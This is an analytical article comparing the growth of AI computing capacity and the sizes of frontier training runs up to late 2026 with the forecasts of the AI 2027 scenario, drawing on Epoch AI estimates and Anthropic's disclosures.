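The 52 million is the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 multiplied by 2.6, the annual growth in computing capacity reported by Li (2026) in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Estimating the total from annual sales gives nearly the same result. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million H100e that year. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that rate, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million. Dean expected annual production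 to grow slightly more slowly, from 11 million to 25 million.

Growth has slowed since 2023, when quarterly sales rose about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from chance. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Google's chips show how quickly a new generation can add capacity. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to 2 million H100e. That one quarter's shipments equal Dean's count of the computing produced worldwide in all of 2023.

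Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 42 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, and if it takes six, about 33 million. Dean's 40 million falls between these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also reports that its estimates typically have a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, so a gap of 30% is weak evidence that chip supply has exceeded the forecast, though better evidence that it has not fallen far short.

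Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world stock at 17.1 million H100e and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This is probably not an independent check, because an earlier Epoch AI dataset has the same growth rate and Nvidia share.

### The leading company's computing

OpenAI says the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had at each date. The last estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 implies a similar total. Neither estimate includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add about 25%.

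OpenAI's computing has thus grown about fourfold a year, faster than the 3.4-fold growth in AI 2027. Training runs could therefore grow fourfold a year without lasting longer or taking a larger share of the company's computing, but fivefold growth would require at least one of these. If OpenAI's computing quadruples again in 2026, to 7 million H100e, it would average about 3.8 million over the year, just below Dean's 4 million. Epoch AI considers that growth plausible because outside forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

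OpenAI's spending gives some reason for doubt. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount and more than either of Dean's figures. But Dean also expected computing to become much cheaper. Dean's figures imply that the leading company would pay $7,500 to $10,000 per H100e for the year in 2026. OpenAI paid nearly $18,000 in 2025, and market prices for renting chips rose about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI's cost per H100e did not fall at all, $50 billion would pay for an average of only 2.8 million, 30% less than in the forecast despite the higher spending.

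It is also unclear which company leads. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100e (interval 1.0 million to 2.5 million), Anthropic had 1.19 million and Meta's AI laboratory had about 1 million. Anthropic has been catching up, and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. That was already close to the year-end figure in Dean's revenue forecast, which had looked extreme in early 2025.

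AI 2027 also assumes that the leading company takes a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, at least as much as Dean assumed. If its computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, a share of 11% becomes 19% by the end of 2027, within the 15 to 20% that AI 2027 forecasts. But in Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% share and grow at these rates hold about 80% within five years. Their growth would have to slow towards that of chip production well before then.

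### Paying for the data centres and powering them

The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) build most of the data centres that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Their capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156 billion for the first quarter of 2026, with more than $1 trillion expected in 2027. Dean also projects $1 trillion for 2027, but for AI data centres alone. Axios notes that some of the companies' spending goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, so their total overstates what they spend on new AI chips, but it also leaves out all smaller builders.

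Epoch AI's collection *The finances of AI* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. It also puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that price, expanding from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to Dean's 10 would cost about $310 billion in two years, for one customer. A case study of Anthropic in the collection nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

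Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold annual growth in their computing would require the world's AI spending to more than double every year. From about $1 trillion in 2027, that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Like longer lead times, this limit applies mainly after 2027.

Power has kept pace with the forecast. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI's worldwide power demand as comparable to that of New York State, which peaks at about 31 gigawatts. This rough comparison uses the rated power of the chips sold, plus an allowance for cooling and other equipment, rather than metered consumption. OpenAI plans to have a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which matches Dean's 10. Reaching 10 gigawatts from 1.9 would require capacity to grow 2.3 times a year, less than the threefold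 growth OpenAI achieved in both 2024 and 2025.

### What a government project could reach

Government funding could make training runs in 2027 larger than the market alone would. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a project led by the American government could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of that year, ten times Dean's figure for Agent-2. The estimate assumes that the government pools private companies' computing and spends 0.8% of national income, the Apollo programme's share at its peak, or about $244 billion a year for three years.

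They reach the estimate in two ways. First, they calculate that this much money would buy enough chips to perform 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days. Second, they project from Nvidia's US sales that the United States will have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, which they calculate could perform around 3e29 FLOP in the same time. But the first calculation uses 8-bit speed. At 16-bit precision it gives about 6e28 FLOP, and 27 million H100e at 40% utilisation would provide about 9e28. The upper bound is therefore three to five times the AI 2027 figure, rather than ten times, if it is measured the way Dean measures Agent-2.

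Running all the chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find that much power, since developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Defense Production Act would let officials give the project's orders priority. They are less sure there would be enough time, because developers normally test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and the project would have to skip or compress many of those steps. Berg and Ho do not predict that such a project will happen. A war over Taiwan might prompt one, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

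## How large training runs have been since 2025

OpenAI has about as much computing as AI 2027 expected its leading company to have, yet no known training run is close to the size it forecast. Much of the difference comes from how companies divide their computing. AI 2027 allocates 40% of the company's computing to training, nearly all of it for one model. The available evidence suggests that the largest final runs use a much smaller share, and that most of the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and serving customers.

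### What share of computing goes into one model

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (March 2026), Denain and Wu estimated what share of each of three companies' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) went to final training runs. They count the pretraining and post-training of released models as final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
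|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5B | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141M | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216M | 12.3% |

The OpenAI row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. For the two Chinese companies the spending figures are firmer, because MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed them before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes it easier to estimate the training compute. Denain and Wu converted that compute into dollars:

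cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining. They matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for computing some months before a model comes out.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training compute went into Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo. The article gives utilisation in reinforcement learning as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. Lower utilisation makes a run more expensive and would raise all these shares somewhat. Z.ai's share could be too high, because its disclosed spending covers only the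 computing it bought from outside providers.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments and be able to use more of its computing for training. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds generally.

These percentages have a different denominator from AI 2027's 40%. Dean divides training by all of the company's computing, including the chips that serve customers, while Denain and Wu divide it by R&D spending alone. In Dean's split for 2026, serving customers takes 28% of the computing and training takes 40%, so training is 56% of the 72% that could count as R&D. With Dean's denominator, $500 million is about 8% of the $6 billion that Dean estimates OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2024.

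The numerators also differ, because Dean counts failed runs and small models as training, while Denain and Wu count only the final runs of released models. Final runs use their chips more fully than experiments do, so their share of operations is larger than their share of spending. Explaining a fivefold gap would still take a great deal of abandoned training. If Agent-2 received 8% of its company's computing instead of 36%, its training run would use about 4e27 FLOP rather than 2e28.

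Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so customers took about 40%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to customers, which is close to Dean's 28%. AI 2027's split between customers and everything else therefore seems about right, but its division within R&D looks wrong.

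None of Anthropic's figures separates final training runs from other R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D computing and AI-driven R&D used about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a regular public measure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and suggest that companies publish an audited breakdown, for example every two weeks. Their invented example gives 64% to "capabilities R&D", which combines experiments, data generation and training, so even the full breakdown would not show the size of a company's largest run.

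### From GPT-4.5 to Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and has not said how much compute it used. Dean estimated 3e26 FLOP for a single OpenAI pretraining run in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the $500 million that Epoch AI assigns to OpenAI's final runs would have paid for about 2.7e26 FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. When it came out, Grok 4 was at the lower edge of Epoch AI's trend, since growth of 4 times a year from GPT-4 gives about 5e26 for that month. By December 2026 the trend had reached 3.5e27 to 8e27, and the known record was 7 to 16 times below it.

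OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5, in August 2025. By outside estimates, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Eli Lifland thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model, a common guess that OpenAI has not confirmed. If the guess is right, OpenAI went from May 2024 to November 2025 without basing a new flagship on a larger pretraining run.

This also makes it harder to say what counts as one run. Lifland notes that "finishes training" has become a bit of a misnomer, because developers keep updating their models with more data or partly retraining them. A model updated over several releases may have used much more compute in total than any one release did.

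In February 2026, the AI 2027 team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Compute growth, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, was closer to schedule, except perhaps for the largest run. The team's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a larger run than GPT-4.5, but it described its uncertainty as extremely wide because companies reveal so little. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is higher than its estimate for GPT-4.5, but they are within a factor of two of each other, which is less than the usual error in such estimates. The scenario's figure was much higher, with Agent-1 finishing its training in February 2026 with about 4e27 FLOP.

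### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run.

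1e26 FLOP is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, which could perform 1e26 operations in just over three days at 30% utilisation. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $190 million, at most roughly 4% of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing in the first half of 2026.

The disclosure does not reveal the size of Anthropic's largest runs. The year's releases included the smaller Haiku and Sonnet models and several versions of the mid-sized Opus, so "most" could be true even if every Mythos and Fable model used more than 1e26. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic has three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and gave no compute figure for any of them. The newest scores 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

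The disclosure also provides little information about other companies. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. If Anthropic is right, a competitor would have needed larger runs to reach the same level.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a training threshold of 1e26 FLOP to define frontier models. Relying on that threshold alone would miss some of the most capable models, which are trained with less computing. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 FLOP instead.

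### How far one careful outsider had to revise

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, changed several of them a day later in a reply to backslashN. All his figures are guesses based on what outsiders can observe, such as model prices and the chips available to each company.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with a pretraining run of 3e26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. To bring them under 1e26 FLOP, he considered a figure four times smaller. He halved the estimate by assuming that Anthropic trained at 16-bit precision, and halved it again by assuming the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. He also lowered his guess of how many parameters the model uses for each token, from 650 billion to 450 billion, and changed his assumptions about training data and serving efficiency. He could not have worked out from a correct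 total which of these assumptions had been wrong.

His guesses for the largest models also changed. He had earlier put the biggest models of 2026, probably including Mythos 5, at about 1.3e27 FLOP. In the reply he still thinks Mythos and Fable may have used more than 1e26 FLOP, but he tentatively uses a figure of 3e26 for Fable 5, which is less than Grok 4's.

Nesov now expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run to use about 1.5e27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, down from 6e27 at 8-bit. His estimate has again fallen fourfold, but much of the drop comes from the change of number format. He notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit precision. The old and new guesses would need almost the same computing time on those chips. On older chips, which are only twice as fast at 8-bit, the new guess would need about half as much hardware as the old one.

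### Why the largest known runs stopped growing

One explanation is that developers found better uses for their chips than a larger pretraining run. The best evidence is Kaplan's published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

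| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can only be compared within a company. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A company that saw these results in early 2025 had good reason to use its next chips for reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which would explain why OpenAI built GPT-5 that way. Epoch AI finds a similar difference across companies. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6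 for non-reasoning models.

Post-training cannot fully explain the progress in 2026, because pretraining also improved quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to better algorithms, and *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall AI progress to them.

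Better algorithms alone don't make small runs the best choice, because a developer could use the same algorithms in a large run and get a still better model. Small runs make sense only if the chips are more valuable for experiments or serving customers. Kaplan's account fits this, since he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, with much of it going to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If the gains from post-training shrink, a company with millions of chips could quickly return to large pretraining runs.

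Developers may also have been waiting for hardware that could serve larger models. To answer customers at a reasonable speed, a company has to hold the whole model in the memory of closely connected chips. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov guessed that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it and Microsoft had enough of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which link 72 chips. He expected them to have enough in mid to late 2026. He also expected Google and Anthropic to get a large supply of Google's Ironwood chips, which can serve larger models too, that year.

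This explanation concerns the cost of using a model rather than training it, and Anthropic clearly had enough chips for training. The explanation implies that larger runs should start to appear from 2026 on. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, may be an early example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names more training compute as another likely factor in the model's unusually large jump in capability. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it could identify, and keeps the details secret. The case for a hardware delay is plausible but rests mostly on guesses about what companies would have done with better racks.

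Finally, larger runs may have taken place without outsiders knowing. The sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss could come from better methods or from a much larger run, and outsiders cannot tell which from the loss alone. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November 2026 with a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship. Anthropic's disclosure showed that outsiders had guessed too high, which is a reason not to assume that hidden runs are huge. It is weaker evidence about the largest run in the industry, because one secret run at any company could break the record.

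### The next large run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. According to 机器之心, Anthropic will use the time to make its models' parameters more secure and to improve its alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

If Nesov's guess of 1.5e27 FLOP is right, this run would use three times as much compute as Grok 4. Pretraining would take about 58 days on one million H100e at 30% utilisation, so it could end in March, followed by post-training. With half as many chips, pretraining would take twice as long and end around May.

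One open forecasting question is whether any developer will carry out a run of 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Such a run would need only twice the compute of Grok 4, and several companies have enough chips. They also had enough in 2026, but no run of that size became known. Anthropic's run could be the first, but a January start leaves about five months to finish it, and outsiders would still need the company to publish how much compute it used.
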